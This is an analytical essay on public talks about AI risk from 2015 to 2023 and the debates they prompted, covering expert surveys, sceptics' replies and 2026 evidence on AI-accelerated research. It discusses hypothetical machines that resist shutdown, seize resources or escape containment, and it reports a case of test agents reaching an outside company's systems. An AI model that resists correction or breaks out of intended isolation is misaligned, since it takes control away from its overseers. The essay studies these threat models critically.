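# Public lectures and TED talks on AI risk by prominent scientists, 2015 to 2023

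## What the talks were and whom they had to convince

Between 2015 and 2023, a philosopher, a neuroscientist, a physicist and several AI researchers gave public talks, most of them for TED, warning that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. They disagreed about how likely this was and what to do about it, but they shared the claim that a capable machine pursuing a misspecified objective may resist correction, even without malice or consciousness.

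### The shared claim

A misspecified objective is a goal that leaves out something people care about, so that achieving it does harm. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, told the story to a TED audience in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told it again in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). Russell calls the Midas difficulty "the value alignment problem", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.

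Suppose that a machine carries out Midas's wish, and that he goes to switch it off after his first meal turns to gold. The machine can't make gold while it is off, so if it can foresee this and act on it, staying on serves the goal it already has. Acquiring more energy or more computers would serve that goal too. A goal that is useful in this way for almost any final goal is called an instrumental goal. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive. If the machine succeeds in protecting itself, the result is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system whose actions matter.

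The speakers were worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A weak machine with a bad goal is mostly a nuisance because its owner can unplug it, but a superintelligent one could anticipate the attempt. Bostrom and others also thought superintelligence might arrive abruptly through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

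Sam Harris, a writer with a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in neuroscience, addressed malice most explicitly. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), he said that he did not expect machines to become "spontaneously malevolent". He feared machines so much more competent than people that a slight divergence of goals could be fatal, "whether they're conscious or not". Bostrom reached the same conclusion by describing intelligence as an optimisation process that steers the future towards particular outcomes, so his argument does not require machines to hate people or feel anything.

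The argument also depends on three assumptions that are easier to attack. The first is that a machine will pursue one objective this single-mindedly. The second is that its developers will fail to notice the mistake while the machine is still weak enough to fix. The third is that sufficiently capable machines will exist soon enough to be worth planning for. Most of the recorded scepticism of about 2015 concerned the third assumption.

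### The talks and their format

TED began as a conference on technology, entertainment and design. It chooses its speakers, edits the recordings and distributes them free online. Its description of Russell's talk gives the format as "18 minutes (or less)", which is enough time for a story, a few jokes and perhaps one idea. Russell told his audience that with enough Greek symbols he could prove a theorem about machines that let people switch them off, but he had to move on without showing any of the proof. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, spoke with him while the crew prepared the stage for the next speaker.

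A public lecture gives the speaker more time than a TED talk and gives the audience a chance to challenge the speaker. The longest example here is Russell's series of BBC Reith Lectures, an annual broadcast series in which each lecture lasts about an hour and includes audience questions. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), a page from his own research centre, he gave four lectures around the United Kingdom and was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen. An hour is enough time to state an objection properly and answer it, whereas most TED speakers have to choose between stating the objection and finishing their argument.

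Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, took the other side in his TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, given at an event TED ran with the company. Booch (2017) argued that people would teach machines to share human values and should not worry about an unlikely threat. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, offered practical steps towards a good outcome in *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (Tegmark, 2018). By 2023 the speakers included people more directly involved in developing the technology or warning about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes as a founding researcher of the alignment field, spoke on TED's main stage that year. Sutskever (2023) gave *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* as chief scientist of OpenAI, a few weeks before the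 upheaval in the company's management. Tegmark also returned to TED in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began lecturing on the subject after leaving Google.

The view counts in the table come from undated copies of web pages saved at different times, so each count is only a lower bound on the current figure.

| Speaker | Training | Venue | Date | Length | Views (date of count) |
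|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Philosophy | TED2015 | Online 27 April 2015 | about 16:30 | 4,632,705 (undated) |
| Harris | Philosophy, neuroscience | TEDSummit | June 2016 | 14:27 | 6,197,515 (undated) |
| Booch (opposing) | Software engineering | TED@IBM | Online by 17 February 2017 | 10:20 | 2,866,438 (undated) |
| Russell | Computer science | TED2017 | April 2017 | 17:35 | 1,465,832 (undated) |
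| Tegmark | Physics | TED2018 | April 2018 | 17:15 | 1,663,696 (undated) |
| Russell | Computer science | BBC Reith Lectures | 2021 | four lectures, about an hour each | – |
| Yudkowsky | Self-taught | TED2023 | April 2023 | 10:32 | – |
| Sutskever | Computer science | TED | 17 October 2023 | – | – |

The last column counts how many times people started a video, so it doesn't rank the talks by influence. It doesn't show whether viewers stayed to the end, what they believed beforehand or whether their beliefs changed, and people who pick out a talk on superintelligence are presumably curious about it already. On undated copies from the same website, Booch's talk against the fear has nearly twice as many views as Russell's talk on what to do about it, but that is little reason to think Booch won the argument. The counts are also an uncertain measure of reach. TED's page lists about 6.2 million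 plays for Harris, while a third-party page lists 3.7 million on YouTube, and the two counts may overlap.

Harris told his audience that most of them would find his scenario "kind of cool", and that this reaction was part of the problem. People can enjoy a talk and share it without changing their opinions.

The view counts are least informative about the people who would have to do the technical work. In 2015, thousands of researchers published papers at the leading machine learning conferences. If they had all watched Harris's talk twice, they would have accounted for less than one per cent of its plays, and the total would be the same whether they liked the talk or hated it.

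### The sceptics of about 2015

A speaker who presented loss of control as an engineering problem was in effect assigning the work to machine learning researchers, who design systems that learn from data. A general audience could press for money or laws, but it could not solve value alignment. Many of the specialists, however, thought the subject premature. Among these skeptics, journalists most often quoted Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company.

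Ng's best-known line, about how far off the threat was, came from a conference in San Francisco: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He allowed that intelligent robots might be possible some day. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had landed on Mars yet. A year later he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI, if it came at all, might take hundreds or thousands of years.

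Ng also thought the evidence was missing. He gave an interview in early 2015 for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which the robotics site Robohub had picked up by 27 February (Siegel 2015). In it he said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he and his colleagues were building to the outcome Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. In his written answer, he explained that AI was still very limited and that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples people have labelled. That was a fair description of the commercial technology of the time, though it has dated badly. The talks gave an experimentalist little to examine, as their illustrations included the myth of Midas and what Bostrom himself called "cartoon examples".

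Some researchers also worried that alarm about AI could do damage. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported that Ng told a deep learning summit in San Francisco that the worst case was widespread unemployment. By 2017 he was arguing that hype about evil AI served to whitewash job losses, and Stanford Graduate School of Business described AI as having an undeserved "image problem". Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, seems to have had a milder worry about public opinion. A commenter in the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (the initials stand for "unfriendly AI") summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, that there was some risk, and that the public overestimated it. According to the commenter, LeCun favoured discussing the problem but not yet acting on it. This account is second-hand,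 so it is better evidence of his general position than of his wording.

Ng spoke of killer robots, evil and sentience, but the speakers' argument doesn't depend on any of them. His point about timing still holds, because a machine that could pursue a misspecified objective with great competence was as far off in 2015 as an evil one.

The comparison with Mars implies not only that human-level AI is distant but also that there would be ample warning and that starting early would be useless. People would have decades to reach Mars, settle there and multiply before crowding became a problem, and nobody could sensibly plan the housing beforehand. Bostrom disputed the point about warning, because an intelligence explosion might leave little time between a machine of ordinary ability and one far beyond its makers. He partly agreed about starting early, since parts of a solution might have to wait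 until the design of the machine was known, but he still thought that every part solved in advance would improve the odds. Two researchers could therefore agree that human-level AI was fifty years away and disagree about whether to begin safety work immediately. The answer depends on how long the work takes and how much of it anyone can do early, and neither side had good evidence on that in 2015.

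### The open letter of January 2015

By the time Bostrom's talk went online, much of the field had already signed an open letter asking for safety research. The letter came out of a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Four days later Musk, who had signed it, promised $10 million for research grants on the same theme.

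The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a mild letter. It says that AI is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge and that research should help to avoid "potential pitfalls". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and an attached list of research directions ranges from economics and law to computer security. The letter itself mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction.

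*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 early signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time *AI Magazine*, a journal of the field's main learned society, printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included the society's president, Tom Dietterich, the three founders of the laboratory DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky, Hinton and Sutskever, and CSER names Tegmark as another. Neither list includes Harris or Ng.

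LeCun and Booch signed as well. A researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away could still want present systems to be robust, and could consistently endorse every sentence of the letter while regarding Bostrom's scenario as fantasy. The signatures are good evidence that prominent researchers considered work on safe and beneficial AI respectable and timely in January 2015, but weak evidence that they worried about loss of control, which the speakers still had to persuade them to take seriously.

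## Nick Bostrom's TED talk of 2015

Bostrom spoke at TED's conference in Vancouver the year after his book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence". In the talk, Bostrom had to reach the same conclusion far more quickly. Most of the steps in his argument are easy to accept one at a time, so this section covers them in order.

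### From apes to superintelligence

Bostrom began by saying that if the Earth had formed a year ago, humans would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. He showed a graph of world economic output over ten thousand years and joked that he wouldn't want to sit on it. Modern life feels normal to the people living it, but on this scale it is an anomaly, and he asked what had caused it.

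Bostrom's first answer was technology, which he traced to the human mind. He compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. He argued that the differences between their brains must be fairly minor, because their lineages separated only about 250,000 generations ago and complicated biological mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Yet those differences took humanity "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles", so another change in whatever does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. The inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but brains didn't do all of this by themselves. Witten's work on superstrings also depended on language, teachers and several centuries of other people's physics.

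Bostrom then turned to machines. Older AI systems contained only the knowledge programmers had put in by hand, whereas by 2015 a single system could learn to play any game on the Atari console. Machines still could not learn and plan across different subjects as people do, and he cited a poll of experts on when they might. He based his account of what could happen after that on physics. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor operates at billions of cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at no more than 100 metres per second, while signals in computers can travel at the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These comparisons make it likely that human intelligence is far below the physical limit. They don't show how quickly anyone could approach that limit, because a fast computer still needs the right program.

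When the talk went online, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quoted its passage on speed. Bostrom said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein or Witten at the other. For someone building AI, he said, it takes many years of hard work to get from zero to a mouse, many more to a chimpanzee and more still to the village idiot, and then "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten". He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so a researcher who can build the first has very nearly built the second. Progress might therefore look slow and harmless until the last step.

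One objection is that intelligence has no single scale, since a mind can be strong in one respect and weak in another. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* replies that by this reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because people allow it. This reply defends the claim about power well, but it defends the claim about speed less well, because a machine that is ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others has no single moment at which it passes Witten.

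Khatchadourian recounts that most AI researchers at a meeting in Asilomar, California, some years before the talk, were also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Nobody knew whether software could rewrite itself without crippling breakdowns, or whether a machine could become much cleverer without slowly learning from experience.

Bostrom has since described a more gradual course. In an interview for Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he said that systems close to human level already exist, and that a sudden discovery leading quickly to superintelligence would have left much less time to prepare. This counts against the most literal reading of the talk, in which far better machines replace those of roughly human ability before almost anyone sees them, but it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion lies ahead. According to Patel (2026),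 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil still disagreed in November 2026 about whether such an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20 per cent.

### Goals, containment and the remedy

A superintelligence would be very good at steering the future towards its goal, but that would not make the goal worth having. Bostrom asked the audience to imagine an AI system with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it realizes that it can produce constant smiles by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles. The early stage matters more than the electrodes, because the goal was already wrong but the system behaved well, so its makers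 had no reason to correct it.

In Bostrom's second example, the machine's goal is to solve a difficult mathematical problem, and it turns the planet into a giant computer so that it can think harder. Gaining computing power is an instrumental goal here, as is getting people out of the way, since they might prevent the machine from finishing. Bostrom used both examples, like the story of Midas, to illustrate a misspecified objective, and did not expect either scenario to happen.

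Bostrom expected listeners to reply that people would shut the machine off. He answered that people might depend on it by then, and asked where the off switch to the Internet was. He argued that chimpanzees have had good reason to switch off humanity but have never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He said that confining the machine to an isolated software environment might not work either, because human hackers find bugs all the time and get into disconnected networks by talking employees into handing over their account details. He concluded that nobody should be confident of keeping a superintelligence locked up forever, and predicted that it would get out "sooner or later."

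The modest claim, that confidence in containment would be misplaced, has some recent support. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents under test at OpenAI had reached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, in July. People had meant to isolate these agents and failed, even though the agents were well short of anything Bostrom would have called superintelligent. The bolder claim, that escape is inevitable, is as open as before, because one failed arrangement is little evidence about the best arrangement people could build. The incident was also not a full loss of control, because people discovered the intrusion within days and could still act against the agents, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence would have planned for that.

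Bostrom did not trust containment, so he wanted a machine that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shared human values. He called writing out everything people care about in a programming language "a task beyond hopeless". Instead, the machine would use its intelligence to learn what people value, and its builders would motivate it to pursue those values or do what it predicted people would approve of. He was "fairly optimistic" that this could work, but it would have to work in unforeseen situations as well as in familiar ones where people can check the results.

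Bostrom's proposal requires an AI to learn human values and be motivated to act on them. Learning them has turned out to be easier, and a machine may be able to describe very well what its owner wants and still do something else. Bostrom told Watson that present systems understand human concepts, but that the alignment problem remains far from solved and the risk considerable.

Bostrom listed open technical questions, including how the machine should make decisions and how it should handle logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about things one could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of pi. He described no algorithm or experiment. Stuart Russell later developed a research programme on machines that learn human preferences.

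### The poll of AI experts

Bostrom does not build AI systems, so his own guess at a date for human-level AI would have carried little weight. He instead cited "some of the world's leading A.I. experts", whose median answer for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group asked. He added that "nobody really knows".

The experts had answered a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the four groups they approached. Two groups had attended conferences that one or both men had organised or hosted, the first on the philosophy and theory of AI and the second on artificial general intelligence. The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

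They defined human-level AI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and called it "high-level machine intelligence", a name that later surveys applied to a stricter standard. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption, or ticked "never". They then estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

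| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI (median year) | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of it (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
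| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

"Leading experts" is a fair description of the 29 most cited authors, but a generous one for the other respondents. The largest group, with 42 per cent of the replies, came from conferences for people who already thought that general intelligence was the right goal, and it pulled the overall median down to 2040. Many of those at the philosophy conference did no technical work. However, the most cited authors gave 2050, so the range in the talk was an honest summary. Bostrom described the standard to his audience as "almost any job", which is stricter than the survey's "most human professions". Respondents might have given later dates if the survey had used his wording.

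Low response rates are a bigger worry, because people who find the subject silly may not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who had not replied, obtained three more answers and found no sign that the others expected later dates, though three answers can't establish much. They also report a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which had very different results. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of those voting chose more than 50 years and another 41 per cent chose never. The question was harder and the audience different, and the results of such polls depend on both. Khatchadourian called them "unscientific", and Müller and Bostrom themselves wrote that they had meant to gauge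 opinion and that nobody should take the results for well-founded predictions.

Bostrom did not mention that the poll's respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence arriving within two years of human-level AI, or that the most cited authors gave it 5 per cent. So the experts he cited for the date mostly rejected the idea that machines would pass Witten moments after reaching the village idiot. A listener could easily have assumed that they supported his whole account, as Peter Haas did. Summarising the talk for the Future of Life Institute a month after it went online, Haas wrote that the polls pointed to superintelligence itself by 2040 or 2050.

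### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In February 2016 Bostrom gave a keynote to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He told a reporter afterwards that he was "surprised by the acceptance" he had met there (*Evolution to AI will be more radical than ape-to-human, says Nick Bostrom*, 2016). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was less accepting. He tweeted, "We run code while Bostrom runs arguments," and called philosophy highly speculative. He had already told Khatchadourian that most of the disagreement was about timescales and that, as a scientist, he wanted to see the evidence.

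The next month, the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. None of the respondents expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that few experts therefore considered AI a threat to humanity.

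Stuart Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was still worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply of November 2016, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked about a date and drawn a conclusion about danger. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either, and he thought that his own poll gave too little weight to late arrival. Other advocates of safety research had taken this position before Etzioni's survey. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued for starting safety work because that work would take several decades.

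The survey results support Dafoe and Russell on this main dispute. In the earlier poll, a typical respondent among the most cited authors gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, and only an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Anyone with those opinions would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, so the two surveys largely agree about timing. Only the earlier one included a question about harm. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. That is better evidence than Etzioni had, but it comes from 29 people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

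Etzioni did find more outright disbelief. A quarter of his respondents said that superintelligence would never come, while only 4 per cent in the earlier poll answered "never" when asked when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing. The questions differ, since someone can expect human-level AI but doubt superintelligence, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Bostrom's groups contained fewer sceptics. In a response printed beneath the reply, Etzioni defended his survey as data on a subject that needed it and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

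The fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive in the first of his periods, which ended in March 2026. Only six of the 80 chose the second, which runs until 2041. Kokotajlo and Erdil would probably both choose it now. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

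## Sam Harris's TED talk of 2016 and Grady Booch's opposing talk

Bostrom had mostly argued about what a superintelligence would want, while Harris spent more of his time on whether people will build one. Booch directed his talk at Bostrom and never mentioned Harris, but his answer as an engineer applies to both.

### Three assumptions

Harris told anyone who doubted that superintelligence was possible, or even inevitable, to find a mistake in one of three assumptions:

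1. Intelligence consists of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

He concluded that people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves, unless something interrupts them.

Harris supported his first assumption by pointing to the brain, which is made only of atoms and can still think flexibly about many subjects. This is strong evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but weaker evidence that engineers will find a way to produce it on computer chips.

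For the second assumption, Harris asked what could stop progress permanently, and suggested a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid or Justin Bieber becoming president. He did not mention more ordinary obstacles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention shortages of power and capital, and report that local opposition helped to end at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles could delay AI for years, but Harris's argument requires only that progress never stops for good.

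He also claimed that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually bring machines to the human level. This isn't quite right, because a machine that improves by half a unit this year, a quarter next year, an eighth the year after, and so on, will improve forever without ever gaining a whole unit. Harris's argument also requires that progress not level off below the human level.

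For the third assumption, Harris described a scale of intelligence with the mathematician John von Neumann at the top, ordinary people below him and a chicken below them. He said the scale very probably extends far beyond von Neumann. Few people who accept the first assumption would dispute this.

Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a write-up for the Future of Life Institute, presented Harris's three assumptions as enough to show that superintelligence is inevitable. To conclude that people would lose control of it, Harris also had to assume that the machine would pursue goals, that those goals would differ from ours in a way that matters, and that people would be unable to correct the difference in time.

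Harris gave little argument that the machine would have goals. In 2016 a listener could reasonably have imagined a very intelligent system that only answered questions. This is harder to believe now that companies sell agents to customers who want tasks carried out. To argue that the machine's goals could differ from ours, he relied on the kind of case Bostrom had made. On correcting the machine, he said that with a superintelligence able to change itself "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". That would be true of a machine that went from harmless to uncontrollable in a single step. If people build many weaker versions first, they get more than one chance, provided those versions show the faults that matter.

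Harris also warned that the first superintelligence could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. It could end most human work and make a few people trillionaires while others starved. It could also fight wars, so even a rumour that an American company was about to deploy one might frighten Russia or China into doing something drastic.

### Ants and the missing alarm

Harris compared people's relationship with a superintelligence to that of ants with people. People don't hate ants and will even step over them on the pavement, but they destroy them without hesitation to put up a building. The comparison explains well how something powerful can do terrible harm without malice. It is less useful for judging whether AI will be indifferent to us, because it assumes that an AI's goals will differ from ours. Developers choose what to train an AI system to do, whereas ants had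 no part in designing human beings.

Harris also complained that people feel no alarm about AI. If he had persuaded the audience that their grandchildren would probably starve, he said, nobody would think, "Interesting. I like this TED Talk." He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion about AI either. He borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in 50 years, and suggested that people would do more than count down the months.

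Harris was especially annoyed by researchers who told the public not to worry because advanced AI was 50 or 100 years away. He quoted one, unnamed, as saying that worrying about "AI safety" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The line was evidently Andrew Ng's, but Ng's published versions don't mention safety, and a researcher can dismiss killer robots and still want safe systems. Harris had a better case when he called the argument from timing a non sequitur. Dafoe and Russell made the same objection to Etzioni that November.

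People's lack of alarm is a failing only if the danger is real and reasonably likely, so it isn't evidence of the danger. Someone who has considered the argument and thinks the danger improbable has no reason to be frightened. Harris said he had no solution beyond getting more people to think about the problem, but he suggested something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and to align AI with human interests.

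### A million weeks in a week

Harris argued that machines could surpass people through speed alone. He imagined a system no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the system should think a million times faster than its makers. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000. By the same reasoning, a six-month lead would put a developer 500,000 years ahead.

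The multiplication is correct, but the factor of a million compares the speed of components. A system's thinking speed also depends on how many steps its program needs to produce a thought, and how many of those steps can't start until earlier ones finish. If the program needs a million times as many consecutive steps as the brain does, it will think no faster than the brain, even with the faster circuits.

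Even a system that did think a million times faster would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a research project takes a year, with nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for results. Thinking a million times faster cuts the nine months to 24 seconds, but the experiments still take three months, so the whole project goes only four times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share *s* of the time, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/*s*.

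AI research has this problem too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a training run contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only something like faster chips will shorten each experiment. Trammell also argues that a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work. Duplication matters less in Harris's example, in which a single team thinks very fast.

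The supply of computing sets another limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that can't fully replace each other, here researchers and computing power. A number called ρ describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and it is negative when research needs both. If both inputs count equally and start at 1, the formula is:

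pace of progress = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose that ρ is −0.2 and the number of researchers grows without limit while computing stays fixed. The researchers' term shrinks towards zero, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times the present one. Forethought gives a ceiling of about 30 for the same ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, however, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times the present pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive, so nobody knows which ceiling is closer to the truth.

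The calculation also equates 20,000 years of thinking with 20,000 years of science. Science had newcomers who disagreed with their teachers and experiments that proved scientists wrong. Trammell notes that copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Harris also drew a more modest conclusion from his calculation when he asked how people could understand or constrain such a mind. To check one week of its reasoning, a person would have to read the equivalent of a million weeks of human thought. The calculation supports this worry better than it supports any forecast of scientific progress, because slow experiments would delay the machine's discoveries but wouldn't help anyone supervise it.

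### The intelligence explosion in 2026

Sam Harris combined speed with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that such an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at everything, including designing machines. Riley Harris, summarising a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that, on this reasoning, a system that has improved itself once is better equipped to do it again, and the cycle may repeat many times.

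*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the cycle of self-improvement could run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents and computers, and needn't involve one program rewriting itself. But AI systems can do more and more of the research without starting such a cycle, which requires each improvement to increase the capacity for making further ones.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In another Anthropic comparison, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery.

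A more demanding test gave weaker results. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions, while METR estimated that each one per cent gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours of work. The starting point left few easy improvements, so the test may understate what AI can do on a fresh problem.

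Whether this help can feed on itself is a question about quantities. Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight other economists tried to answer it in a paper dated 15 September 2026. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing. It occurs when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, so they set this at about 1.
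- **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** They put this at about 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the extra research effort that one more point on the index brings, and they had almost no direct evidence on it.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the threshold is roughly 15 per cent more research effort for each point. To estimate the actual figure, the economists took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, which gives 9 per cent per point. The product is then a little under 0.6, so AI is speeding up research, but not enough to set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

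Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true product lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI was becoming steadily more useful. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. In a July 2026 note on the same work, published by METR (2026), two of the economists said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

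In July, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and said the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". A month earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that AI fully able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how fast automated research would go but wanted preparations to start immediately.

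Harris was right that AI would help improve AI, and it has done so before becoming smarter than its makers. It remains unproven that this process will run away. Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong, because research can run into diminishing returns or shortages even when machines do all of it.

### Harris's credentials and audience

Harris's biography on TED's site lists five *New York Times* bestsellers and a popular podcast, but no work in machine learning. His training in neuroscience is relevant to his assumption about brains and information processing, but it gives him no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve or whether engineers can control it. Much of the talk doesn't depend on trust in his expertise, since anyone can check the speed calculation.

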